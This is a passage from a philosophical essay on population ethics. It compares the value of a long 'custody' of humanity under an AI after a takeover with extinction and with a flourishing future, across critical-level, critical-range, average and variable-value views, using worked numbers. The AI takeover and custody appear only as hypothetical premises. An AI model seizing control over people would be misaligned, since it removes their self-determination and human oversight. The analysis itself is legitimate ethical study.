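Shortening lives has the opposite effect. If people in custody lived for only ten years, each with a lifetime welfare of 0.8, a billion years would contain 10¹⁵ of them. Total welfare would not change, but with c at 3 each life would count as a loss of 2.2, and custody would be worse than extinction. At this quality of life, a person has to live more than 37.5 years to exceed the critical level. A critic could object that two histories with equally good moments, and equally many people alive at each moment, should not differ so much in value.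 A defender could answer that this difference follows from caring about whole lives.

Mogensen applies the same reasoning to a future imagined by the economist Robin Hanson, in which emulated minds, made by scanning human brains, do most of the work. Many would be copies that exist for minutes or hours and finish a single task. Their lifetime welfare would presumably fall below any critical level high enough to satisfy people's intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion, so this future would be a catastrophe on the critical-level view. Custody with fewer but longer lives could then rank above a vast and prosperous digital civilisation.

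Rewarding longevity also requires a way to tell where one life ends and another begins. In a separate paper, Thornley describes a choice of which of two people to create. One might resume the life of an earlier person, Tut. The other, Bukayo, would be new and slightly better off. The total view favours Bukayo. On a critical-level view, the answer depends on whether Tut's life would resume. If it would, and the resumed life adds 5 points, all 5 count, because the view has already subtracted c for Tut. If c is 3, a new life at 6 adds only 3.

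An AI might scan people, store them and restart them once a century. A thousand years of such existence could count as one life or ten. Custody would be worth 7.7 × 10¹⁴ if it is one life and 5 × 10¹⁴ if it is ten. The value of custody would therefore depend on what makes someone the same person over time, even if every moment felt the same either way.

### From a level to a range

Many people doubt that there is one exact level of wellbeing at which adding a person makes no difference. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, describes the intuition of neutrality. Most of us want people's lives to go better, but we do not think that creating more people is good in itself. Adding a miserable person is bad, and adding an extremely happy one may be good, but adding a person anywhere in the wide range between them seems neither good nor bad.

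Neutrality in this range cannot mean that the outcomes are equally good. Suppose that adding someone at 5 and adding the same person at 4 were each equally as good as adding nobody. Adding the person at 5 would then be equally as good as adding them at 4, which is false, because 5 is better for that person and no worse for anyone else. Broome considers whether neutral additions make outcomes incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. He uses the example of a student described by the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Plausibly, neither option was better, but they were not equally good either.

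A critical-range view replaces the single critical level c with a range of values, and one outcome is better than another only if it ranks higher at every value in the range. In an example from Thornley, one population has a single person at welfare 5 and another has three people at welfare 2. When c is 0, the larger population has a value of 6 and the smaller has 5. When c is 4, the larger has −6 and the smaller has 1. If the range includes both values of c, the populations are incomparable.

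Suppose the critical range runs from 3 to 6. Custody at welfare 8 is better than extinction and scores 0.1% at every critical level in the range. Custody at welfare 2 is worse than extinction. A billion years of custody at welfare 5 scores 0.04% at a critical level of 3 and −0.05% at a critical level of 6, so it is not better than extinction, worse than it, or equally good.

Custody at welfare 5 remains incomparable with extinction whether it holds a thousand people or 10⁵². Each life adds 2 to the total if c is 3 and subtracts 1 if c is 6, so a larger population moves the two totals further apart but leaves one above zero and the other below. The flourishing future at welfare 8, however, is better than custody at 5 for every c in the range.

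Critical ranges make outcomes incomparable only when their population sizes differ. When the sizes are equal, c changes both totals by the same amount, so the outcome with more total welfare is better. Thornley finds this implausible because individual lives can also be hard to compare. He contrasts a turbulent life of great highs and lows with a drab one of Muzak and potatoes. Perhaps neither is better, and adding ketchup to the drab life need not make it better than the turbulent one. A comfortable life under an AI and a riskier life in freedom could also be incomparable, but on a critical-range view each life's welfare is a single number, so the two must be ranked.

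Thornley's alternative, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, locates the imprecision within lives. It holds that there is often no exact rate at which a good makes up for a bad, so some combinations of goods and bads are incomparable with others. This makes comparisons between populations imprecise too.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome's main objection to critical ranges is that adding lives within them, which is supposed to be neutral, can cancel losses to other people. He calls this neutrality greedy. Suppose a man lives alone at welfare 8, and the critical range runs from 3 to 6. Adding a woman at 4 does not make things worse. Changing his welfare to 7 and hers to 5.5 is then an improvement, since her gain exceeds his loss and they become more equal. The final outcome therefore cannot be worse than the original. But it differs from the original only by a loss to him, which is bad, and the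 addition of a person within the critical range, which was supposed to be neutral.

The effect can be large over a million years of custody. Suppose 10¹¹ people live in custody during that time at welfare 4, and each of the eight billion people now alive ends up one point worse off than under extinction. Taken alone, that harm makes custody worse by 8 × 10⁹. If c is 3, the new lives add 10¹¹, for a net gain of 9.2 × 10¹⁰. If c is 6, they subtract 2 × 10¹¹, for a net loss of 2.08 × 10¹¹. Custody and extinction are therefore incomparable, as they would have been without the harm to people now alive.

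With these numbers, custody could leave each of the eight billion people up to 12.5 points worse off than extinction would and still not be worse than extinction. A loss of that size would turn a very good life at 8 into a terrible one at −4.5. Likewise, custody would not be better than extinction even if it gave every living person 20 more points than extinction would.

The effect depends on the number of new lives. A thousand years of custody at welfare 4 adds only 10⁸ lives, too few to offset the one-point loss, so custody is worse than extinction. After about 80,000 years of custody, the two become incomparable.

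The neutral range was attractive because it let us ignore changes in population, and Broome thinks greediness makes it useless for that purpose. Climate change will kill a great many people and change how many are born for centuries. If those births were neutral but greedy, the births and deaths together would probably be neutral too, and we would have to conclude that climate change was not bad. Broome calls this absurd and concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare. He suggests that part of the original intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility. A couple who could improve the world by having a child may do nothing wrong by deciding not to.

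Some defenders of ranges accept greediness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, argues that it is acceptable, and that outcomes can be incomparable because it is permissible to prefer either. The example of Sartre's student helps show why this is reasonable. If he may either stay with his mother or join the Free French, a slightly better bed in the barracks does not oblige him to enlist. Small gains and losses often fail to settle a choice between incomparable options, and a loss of one point alongside 10¹¹ new lives could be another such case.

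That reply is less convincing for large losses. Thornley shows that enough lives in the critical range can prevent any good population from being better than any bad one. For example, the flourishing future might contain its 10¹⁷ lives at welfare 8 and another 2 × 10¹⁸ at welfare 5, while a second future contains 10¹⁷ lives at −8. With c at 6, the first future has a value of −1.8 × 10¹⁸ and the second −1.4 × 10¹⁸, so the second is better. With c at 3, the first is much better. On a critical-range view they are therefore incomparable, although everyone in the first has a life well worth living and everyone in the second has a life worth avoiding.

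Another reading of the range, which Thornley attributes to Broome, is that there is exactly one critical level but its location is vague. It would then be neither clearly true nor clearly false that custody at 4 is better than extinction. The same losses would still leave the ranking unsettled, but this would be because "better" is vague, and the view's defenders would no longer have to claim that the new lives are neutral.

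### Ranges that narrow as numbers grow

In *The structure of critical sets* (2025), Bossert, Susumu Cato and Kohei Kamaga correct a common belief that two definitions of critical-range views are equivalent. The first counts one outcome as at least as good as another if it is at least as good for every critical level c in the range. The second requires it to be strictly better for every c whenever the populations differ in size.

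The definitions disagree only at the ends of the range. If the range runs from 3 to 6 inclusive, custody at exactly 6 is better than extinction on the first definition, because it adds no value when c is 6 and positive value when c is lower. On the second definition, it is incomparable with extinction. At 5.99, it is incomparable on both definitions, so the choice of definition makes little difference to how custody ranks.

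*Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) changes the theory more. It starts with a single critical level and adds a margin. When two populations differ in size, one is better only if its critical-level value exceeds the other's by the required margin, which can depend on the difference in size. If the margin grows in proportion to that difference, the result is an ordinary critical range. For example, a critical level of 4.5 with a margin of 1.5 per extra person gives a range from 3 to 6.

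The margin could also be constant. The range of welfare in which two outcomes are incomparable then narrows as the difference in the number of people grows. With a critical level of 4.5 and a constant margin of a billion points, the range is −5.5 to 14.5 for the 10⁸ people in a thousand years of custody, but only 4.49 to 4.51 for the 10¹¹ people in a million years. A million years of custody is better than extinction at welfare 5 and worse at welfare 4, and both rankings stay the same if everyone now alive loses one point.

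This solves the problem of greediness in large populations but creates it in small ones. A thousand years of custody at welfare −5 would not be worse than extinction, although everyone born into it would have a life worth avoiding. One extra birth could also stop a serious harm from making the outcome worse. If 900 million people each lost a point and the population stayed the same size, the outcome would be worse. If one person at 4.5 were also added, the margin of a billion points would apply and the outcome would no longer be worse. An intermediate margin, such as one proportional to the square root of the difference in numbers, would reduce both problems without removing either.

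### The Strong Sadistic Conclusion

A positive critical level implies the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, which is the claim that for any population of awful lives, some larger population of lives worth living is worse. The weaker Sadistic Conclusion is only that adding some bad lives can be better than adding some good ones. The average view avoids the strong version because it ranks every population with positive average welfare above every population with negative average welfare.

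If the critical level c is 3, a million years of custody at welfare −8 subtracts 1.1 × 10¹², and a billion years at welfare 2 subtracts 10¹⁴. The view therefore ranks the million years higher, although everyone in that population has a life worth avoiding and everyone in the billion-year population has a life as good as the average so far. Even 90 million years at −8 would rank slightly above a billion years at 2.

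Blackorby and colleagues accept this implication and give two reasons. First, they break it into steps. If we start with a population at −8 and raise everyone to 2, things get better. Each person we then add at 2 makes things slightly worse, and enough additions will cancel the improvement. Anyone who agrees that lives below c are undesirable should expect this result. This explains where the conclusion comes from, but it will not persuade someone who denies that adding a life at 2 makes the world worse.

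Their second reason is that the conclusion concerns only poor outcomes. If some available outcome has an average welfare above c, the critical-level view will rank such an outcome first, and nobody will have to choose between the awful lives and the mediocre ones. In the worked case, the flourishing future easily meets this condition. After a takeover, however, the flourishing future might be unavailable, and extinction would leave the average at 2, so the ranking of bad outcomes would matter.

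Blackorby and colleagues also construct a restricted version that avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. It ranks outcomes by the critical-level formula when average welfare is above c, by average welfare when the average is between zero and c, and by total welfare when the average is zero or below. Any outcome in a higher range is better than any outcome in a lower one.

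With c at 3, this version makes a billion years of custody at 2 exactly as good as extinction, because both leave the all-time average at 2. Custody would be worse than extinction if the past average had been slightly higher, and better if it had been slightly lower. The ranking therefore depends again on the welfare of the ancient Egyptians, and the argument for a constant critical level no longer applies. Blackorby and colleagues would keep the original view if they had to choose, because they care more about existence independence than about avoiding the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

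Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma*, identified the critical ranges that avoid both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions. Bossert and colleagues add the requirement that a mere addition never makes things worse. A range meets all three conditions if it starts at or below zero and ends above it. The range from 3 to 6 fails because adding lives at welfare 2 is worse at every critical level it contains. A range from 0 to 6 meets all three conditions but leaves far more outcomes unranked. A billion years of custody at any welfare between 0 and 6 would be neither better nor worse than extinction, while custody at 8 would still score 0.1%.

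## How past animals and distant life change the scores

The worked case counts only humans, so its background population is the 120 billion people who have lived so far. A larger background would not change custody's score on the total view or critical-level views, but it can change the score greatly on average and variable-value views. Humans are a tiny minority of the creatures that have lived on Earth, and if other animals have welfare, an average over everyone who ever lives has to include them.

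Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, average and variable-value views come to agree with a critical-level view about which outcomes are better and by how much. The critical level in that view is the background's average welfare. When people are equally well off in both futures, a billion years of custody gets 0.1% of the gap on critical-level views. A large enough background must therefore bring the 99.9% it gets on the average view down to about the same figure.

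### Why an average starts to behave like a sum

Suppose the background contains Z lives with average welfare c, and we add N lives with total welfare T. The average rises by

(cZ + T) ÷ (Z + N) − c = (T − cN) ÷ (Z + N).

The numerator, T − cN, is the value of the added lives on a critical-level view with critical level c. The average view divides this value by the number of lives in all of history. If the background is far larger than anything we might add, that number is nearly the same for every option, so dividing by it hardly affects the comparison. Tarsney and Thomas give the example of a background of 10¹⁰⁰ lives at welfare zero. Adding the one of two much smaller populations with more total welfare would then raise the average more, so the average view would agree with the total view.

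For the average view, they also work out how large the background has to be. Let |X| and |Y| be the sizes of two populations we could add, and V(X) and V(Y) their critical-level values. If V(X) is greater than V(Y), the average view also prefers X whenever

Z > (|X| × V(Y) − |Y| × V(X)) ÷ (V(X) − V(Y)).

If the background population has Z lives at average welfare zero, the average view ranks futures X and Y by comparing V(X) ÷ (Z + |X|) with V(Y) ÷ (Z + |Y|), where V is a future's total welfare and |X| and |Y| are the numbers of people. Setting the two equal and solving for Z gives the background size at which the ranking changes. For a billion years of custody at welfare 9 and the flourishing future at welfare 8, this threshold is about 1.25 × 10¹³ lives. With a smaller background, the slightly happier people in custody rank higher, and with a larger one the flourishing future does.

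The average and critical-level views need a much larger background population to agree about the size of the difference. When people in both futures are equally well off, custody's share on the average view is its critical-level share multiplied by (Z + M) ÷ (Z + N), where M is the number of lives in the flourishing future. For a billion years of custody, this factor is almost 1,000 if only humans count. It approaches 1 only when the background population is much larger than that of the flourishing future.

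Variable-value views reach the same limit because a large background already brings the function g close to its ceiling. Further lives still raise g slightly, but as the background grows, this gain shrinks faster than the gain in the average. No single background size is large enough for all these views, because g can be chosen to keep a view close to the total view up to any population size.

### How many animals have lived

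Tarsney and Thomas start from low estimates of the number of wild animals alive today: 10¹¹ mammals, and 10¹³ vertebrates of all kinds, most of them fish. Prehistoric numbers were presumably similar or higher, because humans have displaced so many wild animals since. They assume that one animal in ten dies each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about ten years. Mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs then number at least

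10¹¹ × 0.1 × 66 million years = 6.6 × 10¹⁷,

and vertebrates over the last 500 million years at least

10¹³ × 0.1 × 500 million years = 5 × 10²⁰.

*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* assumes one death per year for each living mammal and ten for each living vertebrate, which raises the totals to 6.6 × 10¹⁸ mammals and 5 × 10²² vertebrates. These rates are deliberately low, since most wild animals die young. The roughly 10¹¹ past humans hardly affect either total.

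Weighting animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons gives a much smaller figure. If 10¹¹ mammals were alive at any time over the past 66 million years, they lived 6.6 × 10¹⁸ years in total, equal to 6.6 × 10¹⁶ human lives of a century each. The calculation uses mice as the typical mammal, and humans have about 2,875 times as many cortical neurons as mice. Dividing by 2,875 leaves the equivalent of 2.3 × 10¹³ human lives, which Tarsney and Thomas round down to 10¹³.

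The table adds each of these backgrounds to the 120 billion past humans. It sets the animals' average welfare at zero and keeps welfare at 8 in both futures. The comparison leaves out future animals for now.

| Animals in the background | 1 million years of custody | 1 billion years of custody |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 99.9% |
| 10¹³ (mammals, weighted) | 1% | 90.8% |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ (mammals) | 1.2 in a million | 0.12% |
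| 10²⁰ (vertebrates, rounded down) | one in a million | 0.10% |
| Total view, any background | one in a million | 0.1% |

An animal at welfare zero adds nothing to total welfare, but it still counts in the number we divide by to get the average. After 6.6 × 10¹⁷ such lives, a billion years of custody raises the average from almost zero to only 0.001, while the flourishing future raises it to about 1.05. Custody therefore ranks high on the average view only if we leave most animals out of the average.

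When the weighted animals are included, a billion years of custody still scores highly because its 10¹⁴ lives outnumber the background. A million years contains only 10¹¹ lives, so its score falls sharply. Custody would have to last about 100 million years to close half of the gap, compared with 1.2 million if only humans count. The rounding also matters somewhat, since a billion years would score 81% with 2.3 × 10¹³ weighted animals.

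The calibrated variable-value view gives practically the same scores for a billion years of custody, because each of these backgrounds is well above the view's saturation size.

Asheim and Zuber's rank-discounted view is an exception. If every past creature was worse off than the people in custody, a billion years of custody keeps its score of almost 100%, however many animals there were. If the background contains enough lives slightly better than those in custody, adding people at welfare 8 makes the world worse. Tarsney and Thomas derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion, which they say "seems crazy". It is that adding one life just below the best in the background can do so much harm that no number of even better lives would make up for it.

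### Life beyond Earth

Distant life could enlarge the background further. Light has had time to reach us from about 400 billion galaxies, but we could in principle travel to only about 20 billion of them. Measurements of the curvature of space suggest that the whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could reach. If life arises independently in many places, Tarsney and Thomas expect at least 99% of that life to be too far away for us to affect.

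On the average view, one distant civilisation with 10¹⁷ lives, as many as in the flourishing future, would cut the score of a billion years of custody to 0.2%, and a thousand such civilisations would cut it to 0.10%. These scores assume that the civilisations' average welfare is below 8. If it were above 8, both human futures would lower the average and extinction would rank highest.

Such civilisations are speculative, and Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident about them than about past animals. Mogensen cites a projection of about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets in the observable universe, most of which formed before Earth. Yet astronomers have found no sign of life on any of them, which suggests that Earth is unusual in some way. It may be unusual only in having produced a species with cumulative technology, in which case animals could be common elsewhere even if civilisations are rare.

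### What the background does to the value of survival

Tarsney and Thomas apply their theorem to existential catastrophes, by which they mean events that drastically reduce the future population. Custody would count as one because so few people would live in it.

In their example, ten billion people live now at welfare 1, 10¹⁷ would live later at welfare 2, the background population has an average welfare of zero, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The exchange rate in the table is the welfare each present person should give up, per unit of probability, for a very small reduction in that chance. The last column shows how much welfare each should give up for a reduction of one in a billion.

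| View and background | Exchange rate | Worth giving up for a one-in-a-billion reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Average view, no background | 2 | 0.0000002% of each person's welfare |
| Average view, 10¹³ lives | 4,001 | 0.0004% |
| Average view, 10²⁰ lives | 20 million | 2% |
| Critical level of zero, any background | 20 million | 2% |

When the background is much smaller than the present generation, the importance of avoiding catastrophe hardly depends on population size. When the background is larger than the present generation but smaller than the future population, the importance grows with the size of the background, but a larger future population adds almost nothing. When the background is far larger than the future population, the importance grows in proportion to the number of future people, as it does on a critical-level view.

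Counting animals therefore removes much of the reason to care less about the long future on the average view than on the total view. When the average includes only humans, one extra point of welfare for each person now alive is worth about 1% of what the flourishing future adds. Including 10²⁰ background animals lowers this to about one part in a hundred million, as on the total view.

### Better than extinction, but not by much

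Including animals in the background shrinks custody's score, but it can also make it easier for custody to rank above extinction. On the average view, that ranking depends on the background's average welfare, not its size. If only humans count, a billion years of custody at welfare 1.5 scores −8%. Including the weighted animals lowers the past average from 2 to about 0.02, and the same custody scores 17%. If every mammal counts fully, it scores 0.02%, which is still above extinction.

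Animals' average welfare may be below zero. Many species produce far more offspring than can survive, and almost all of the offspring die before they reproduce. Some philosophers and economists infer from this that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, but Mogensen thinks the arguments are far from conclusive. Tarsney and Thomas think the average is probably close to zero for small, short-lived animals, and find it plausible that the average is negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain.

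When a large background population has an average welfare of −1, the average view behaves like a critical-level view with a critical level of −1. A life at 2 then adds 3, while a life at −2 subtracts only 1. Mogensen points out that such a view could count human survival as desirable even if future lives were on average not worth living. In the worked case, a billion years of custody at −0.5 would rank above extinction, scoring about 5% of the gap with 10¹³ weighted animals and 0.006% with 6.6 × 10¹⁷ unweighted ones. A defender of the average view who includes animals therefore gets a more cautious score for good custody, but may have to rank some kinds of bad custody above extinction.

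Future animals raise a separate problem for critical-level views, which ignore only animals that exist in every outcome. If custody preserves the biosphere for a billion years and extinction does not, custody leads to 10¹⁹ more mammals at the rates above. If their welfare averages zero and the critical level is 3 for every creature, they subtract 3 × 10¹⁹ from the value of the world, while the people in custody add only 5 × 10¹⁴. Mogensen notes that a positive critical level makes most animal lives count against the world even if they are slightly good.

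Blackorby and colleagues would set a lower critical level for species whose members have less sense of their own past and future, and a level of zero for those that live only in the present. Mogensen objects that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, because enough ants with lives barely worth living would then be better than any population of flourishing humans.

### Counting animals for less

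A defender of the average view who wants to keep custody's high score could give animals less weight. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that a mouse might count as a fiftieth of a person. If all mammals had that weight, the background would be about 10¹⁶, and a billion years of custody would score about 1%.

For custody to close half of the gap, the background has to shrink to about 10¹⁴. Each past mammal would then have to count as about 1/6,600 of a person, or each vertebrate as about 1/5,000,000 if all vertebrates are included. Weighting by neurons and lifespan gives each mammal about 1/29,000, which is small enough, but this is only one of several possible rules.

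Any such weights conflict with the idea that equal interests deserve equal consideration. They count a mouse as less of the population than a person, so that it lowers the average less than a person with the same welfare would. A defender of the weights cannot justify them just by saying that a mouse's life contains less welfare than a human life, because the calculation already sets animals' welfare at zero.

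### Counting only what we can affect

Another option is to average only over our causal future, meaning everything our choices could still influence. This excludes past animals and unreachable civilisations, and also answers the complaint about ancient Egypt.

Tarsney and Thomas object that averaging only over an agent's own future gives up much of consequentialism's appeal, which is the idea that we have reason to make the world as a whole better. Someone who raised the average in their own future but lowered it across all of history would make the world worse by the average view's own standard.

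Their other objection is that people who accept the same theory and have the same information can work against each other. Suppose an earlier agent must create either one person at welfare 0, who will die before a later agent acts, or one person at −1, who will live afterwards. The later agent will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6.

| Earlier choice | Later choice | Average in the earlier agent's future | Average in the later agent's future |
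|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One person at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One person at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One person at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the earlier agent creates the person at 0, the later agent will create one person at 6. If the earlier agent creates the person at −1, the later agent will create three people at 5. The earlier agent prefers an average of 3.5 to an average of 3, so it creates the person at −1. Both agents would have preferred a person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

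The restriction may still leave too large a background, because some future creatures will live at the same welfare levels whatever we do. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that this holds for most wild animals over the next century, which would include 10¹² mammals or 10¹⁴ vertebrates. A billion years of custody would score 99% with the mammals as background and 50% with the vertebrates. But their estimate concerns ordinary choices, and an AI that boiled the oceans in one outcome but not in another would affect nearly every animal on Earth.

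### Counting only humans

Leaving animals out of the average restores the score of 99.9%, but treats their welfare as irrelevant. A defender might say that the average view concerns how well human history goes, and that animals matter in some other way. But then the theory no longer ranks whole outcomes, and the defender still has to explain how to combine the value of human history with everything else.

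It is also unclear who counts as human. Mogensen imagines a future in which no human organisms remain but billions of scanned human minds live on in virtual bodies. Many people would not regard this as extinction in the usual sense. But if these minds count towards the average because they resemble ours, similar minds in distant galaxies seem to count too. Including one large civilisation of them would reduce custody's score to 0.2%.

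### Being unsure about the background

The scores so far treat the size of the background as known. Suppose instead that someone assigns a 99% chance to a background of 10²⁰ sentient animals at welfare zero, and a 1% chance to no animals being sentient. If they rank prospects by expected average welfare, a billion years of custody scores 88%. The flourishing future raises the average by 6 points if only humans are sentient, but by only 0.008 if the animals are too, so the unlikely case contributes most of the expected gain. Even a one in 750 chance that only humans are sentient would give custody a score of about 50%.

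*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives an extreme example of this. Ava holds the average view and thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance of solipsism, meaning that she is the only being who exists. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand others. If there are 10¹⁸ other beings when solipsism is false, the selfish option has a thousand times the expected value, because her one unit would raise the average by a full unit if she were alone.

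*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* also discusses a rule proposed by Teruji Thomas, which divides expected total welfare by expected population size. On this rule, custody's score in the example falls from 88% to 0.1%. But the rule can prefer an option that is worse however things turn out. Suppose a coin toss decides between two results:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Score on Thomas's rule |
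|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Second | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

The second option gives a higher average whichever outcome occurs, yet the rule ranks the first higher. An average view that includes animals therefore needs a defensible theory of risk before it can give custody a firm score.

Tarsney and Thomas describe how others could exploit this dependence on distant facts. Total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy could create vast numbers of small animals with welfare close to zero and send us the evidence. Anyone here who held the average view would then have to act almost like a total utilitarian. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a weighty objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

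### Adding people to a world that already has a past

Many people adopt the average view to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, but it reliably does so only if we compare whole populations with nobody else in the world. If 6.6 × 10¹⁷ animals have already lived at average welfare zero, adding just over eight trillion people at welfare 0.01 raises the average more than adding ten billion people at welfare 8. The total view starts to favor the larger group at almost exactly the same size.

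Tarsney and Thomas call the general result Repugnant Addition: for any population of excellent lives, there is some background population for which adding enough lives barely worth living would be better than adding the excellent lives. Average and variable-value views also imply Strong Sadistic Addition: for any population of awful lives, adding enough lives worth living can be worse than adding the awful ones. Suppose distant civilisations contain 10²⁰ lives at welfare 5. On the average view, adding 33 billion people at welfare 1 is then worse than adding ten billion at −8.

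An additive view with a fixed critical level implies only one of these results, and which one depends on whether the level is positive. Average and variable-value views imply both because their effective critical level changes with the background population. Tarsney and Thomas find the results nearly as hard to accept as the original Repugnant and Strong Sadistic Conclusions.

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that the usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion is too narrow because it leaves out cases that include people unaffected by the choice. Every real choice has such people, since they include the dead. In one of their examples, ten people already exist at a welfare level of −10, and we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at 0.000001. The average view ranks adding the 10,000 higher, because it raises the average from −10 to about −0.01, while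 adding the ten raises it only to −0.5. The total view ranks adding the ten people at 9 higher.

Their main theorem concerns what they call the very repugnant conclusion: in some circumstances, it is better to add many terrible lives together with a huge number of barely good ones than to add excellent lives. For instance, if there are 6.6 × 10¹⁷ animals at zero, then on the average view it is better to add a billion people at −8 and nine trillion at 0.01 than to add ten billion at 8.

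The theorem covers any complete and consistent ranking that treats people impartially and meets two conditions. First, a limited change to a small group must matter less and less as the rest of the population grows. Second, the ranking must pass one of two modest tests, such as preferring a population in which everyone has the same positive welfare to one in which everyone has the same negative welfare. Total, average and variable-value views qualify. Views with a positive critical level fail both tests, but a further result covers them by allowing tiny benefits for existing people as well as new ones.

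Spears and Budolfson conclude that population ethics should not try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because every plausible theory implies some version of it. Their conclusion depends on the claim that adding unaffected people does not make a repugnant choice less repugnant. Someone who holds the average view could deny that claim, since on that view the value of a new life depends partly on the rest of the population. But they would then have to explain why animals that died millions of years ago make it acceptable to prefer trillions of barely good lives to billions of excellent ones.

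## Certain custody against a gamble on a flourishing future

Someone might have to choose between certain custody and a gamble that leads to either a flourishing future or extinction. Anyone who ranks prospects by expected value can decide by comparing the probability of flourishing with custody's share of the gap. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected value is the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by those probabilities.

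Suppose the gamble leads to the flourishing future with probability p and to extinction otherwise. It is exactly as good as certain custody when

V(custody) = p × V(flourishing future) + (1 − p) × V(extinction).

Custody closes some share of the gap in value between extinction and the flourishing future, and that share is the probability p at which the gamble is as good as certain custody. If custody closes 30% of the gap, it is worth as much as a gamble with a 30% chance of the flourishing future and a 70% chance of extinction.

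This reading makes the share less arbitrary. Squaring a theory's values changes which gambles are worth taking, so anyone with firm views about gambles has a reason to prefer one set of numbers. According to Tarsney and Thomas, if a difference in value measures how much better one outcome is than another, then p times that difference should roughly measure how much better it is to have a chance p of getting the better outcome.

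Counting only humans, if custody lasts a billion years at welfare 8, the average view favours gambling on the flourishing future only when the chance of success exceeds 99.9%. At a 99% chance, the gamble has an expected average of 7.94, compared with 7.99 for certain custody. Someone who maximises the expected average would therefore give up a 99% chance of 10¹⁷ good lives to avoid a 1% chance of extinction. On the total view, the gamble is better once the chance of success exceeds 0.1%.

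### Three rules for averages under risk

The average view ranks outcomes, so it needs a further rule to rank prospects. Tarsney and Thomas treat maximising the expected average as the natural default, but say it is less well supported than maximising expected value is on critical-level views.

*Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2020) discusses Thomas's rule of dividing expected total welfare by expected population. They call the rule unusual but consider it better behaved than two more obvious alternatives. One is the expected value of average welfare. The other takes everyone who might exist, works out each person's expected welfare assuming they exist, and averages the results.

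| Rule | Certain custody | 1% chance of the flourishing future | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected average | 7.993 | 2.06 | 99.9% |
| Expected total ÷ expected population | 7.993 | 7.9993 | 0.1% |
| Average over possible people | 7.993 | 7.99999 | any chance is enough |

All three rules agree with the average view when the outcome is certain, yet they give completely different advice about the gamble.

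Dividing the expected total by the expected population weights each outcome by its population as well as its probability. A 1% chance of 10¹⁷ further lives is 10¹⁵ expected lives, compared with 120 billion past lives. Extinction is 99% likely, but it hardly lowers the score because it adds no further lives. When people in both futures are equally well off, the rule favours the option with more expected people. The gamble breaks even with custody when p × 10¹⁷ equals 10¹⁴, so the break-even probability p is 0.1%, the same as on the total view.

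The ratio rule does not always agree with the total view. If people in custody have a welfare of 5, the total view favours the gamble only if the chance of the flourishing future is at least 0.06%. For the ratio rule, the threshold is only 1.2 in a million. At that chance, the expected number of further people, with a welfare of 8, equals the number who have already lived, with a welfare of 2, so the average is 5. If people in custody have a welfare of 8.1, the ratio rule ranks certain custody above even a certain flourishing future.

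The third rule is more extreme because it ignores how likely people are to exist. Nearly everyone who might exist under the gamble would live in the flourishing future at welfare 8. The gamble therefore scores 7.99999 even if that future has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening.

### Which rule to reject

McCarthy and colleagues reject the expected average because it violates a condition they call Anteriority. Under this condition, two prospects are equally good if every person faces the same chances in both, including the same chance of not existing. The expected average can differ between two such prospects because it also depends on who exists alongside whom.

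Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, turn this dependence into an objection. In their example, a fair coin decides what happens to Ann and Bob:

| | First option, heads | First option, tails | Second option, heads | Second option, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | does not exist | 1 | does not exist |
| Bob | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

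The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob has an even chance of 1 or 7 under the first option and an even chance of 1 or 9 under the second, so the second is better for him. But the expected average is 4 under the first option and only 3 under the second, because Bob gets the 9 when Ann also exists, so it counts for half as much as it would if he were alone.

A defender might reply that benefits matter less in a larger population, as the average view implies even without risk. This reply is consistent, but it commits the defender to ranking a prospect lower even though it is better for the only person it affects. The example also involves no miserable lives, so the defender cannot answer it by disputing where zero welfare lies.

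The ratio rule ranks the second option higher, at 3.67 to 3, but it has two serious faults of its own. One is that it can rank an option higher even though that option gives a lower average whatever happens, as the earlier coin-toss example showed.

The ratio rule also violates strong independence, the central principle of expected utility theory. Under this principle, mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome should not change which is better. The ratio rule scores certain custody at 8.1 and a certain flourishing future at 8, so it ranks custody higher. But if each has only a 1% chance of happening, with extinction otherwise, custody scores 7.45 and the flourishing future scores 7.9993, which reverses the ranking.

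Averaging over possible people avoids neither problem. Gustafsson and Spears show that this rule can also favour an option with a lower average in every state. Harsanyi seems to have defended the rule in correspondence with Ng, although he endorsed the expected average elsewhere.

Someone who holds the average view must therefore either recommend against the interests of everyone affected or sometimes choose an option that is certain to turn out worse by the view's own standard. The second seems harder to defend, because a rule for risk is meant to help people reach better outcomes. That is a reason to keep the expected average, along with its strong preference for certain custody, though the choice is not easy.

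### When small populations dominate

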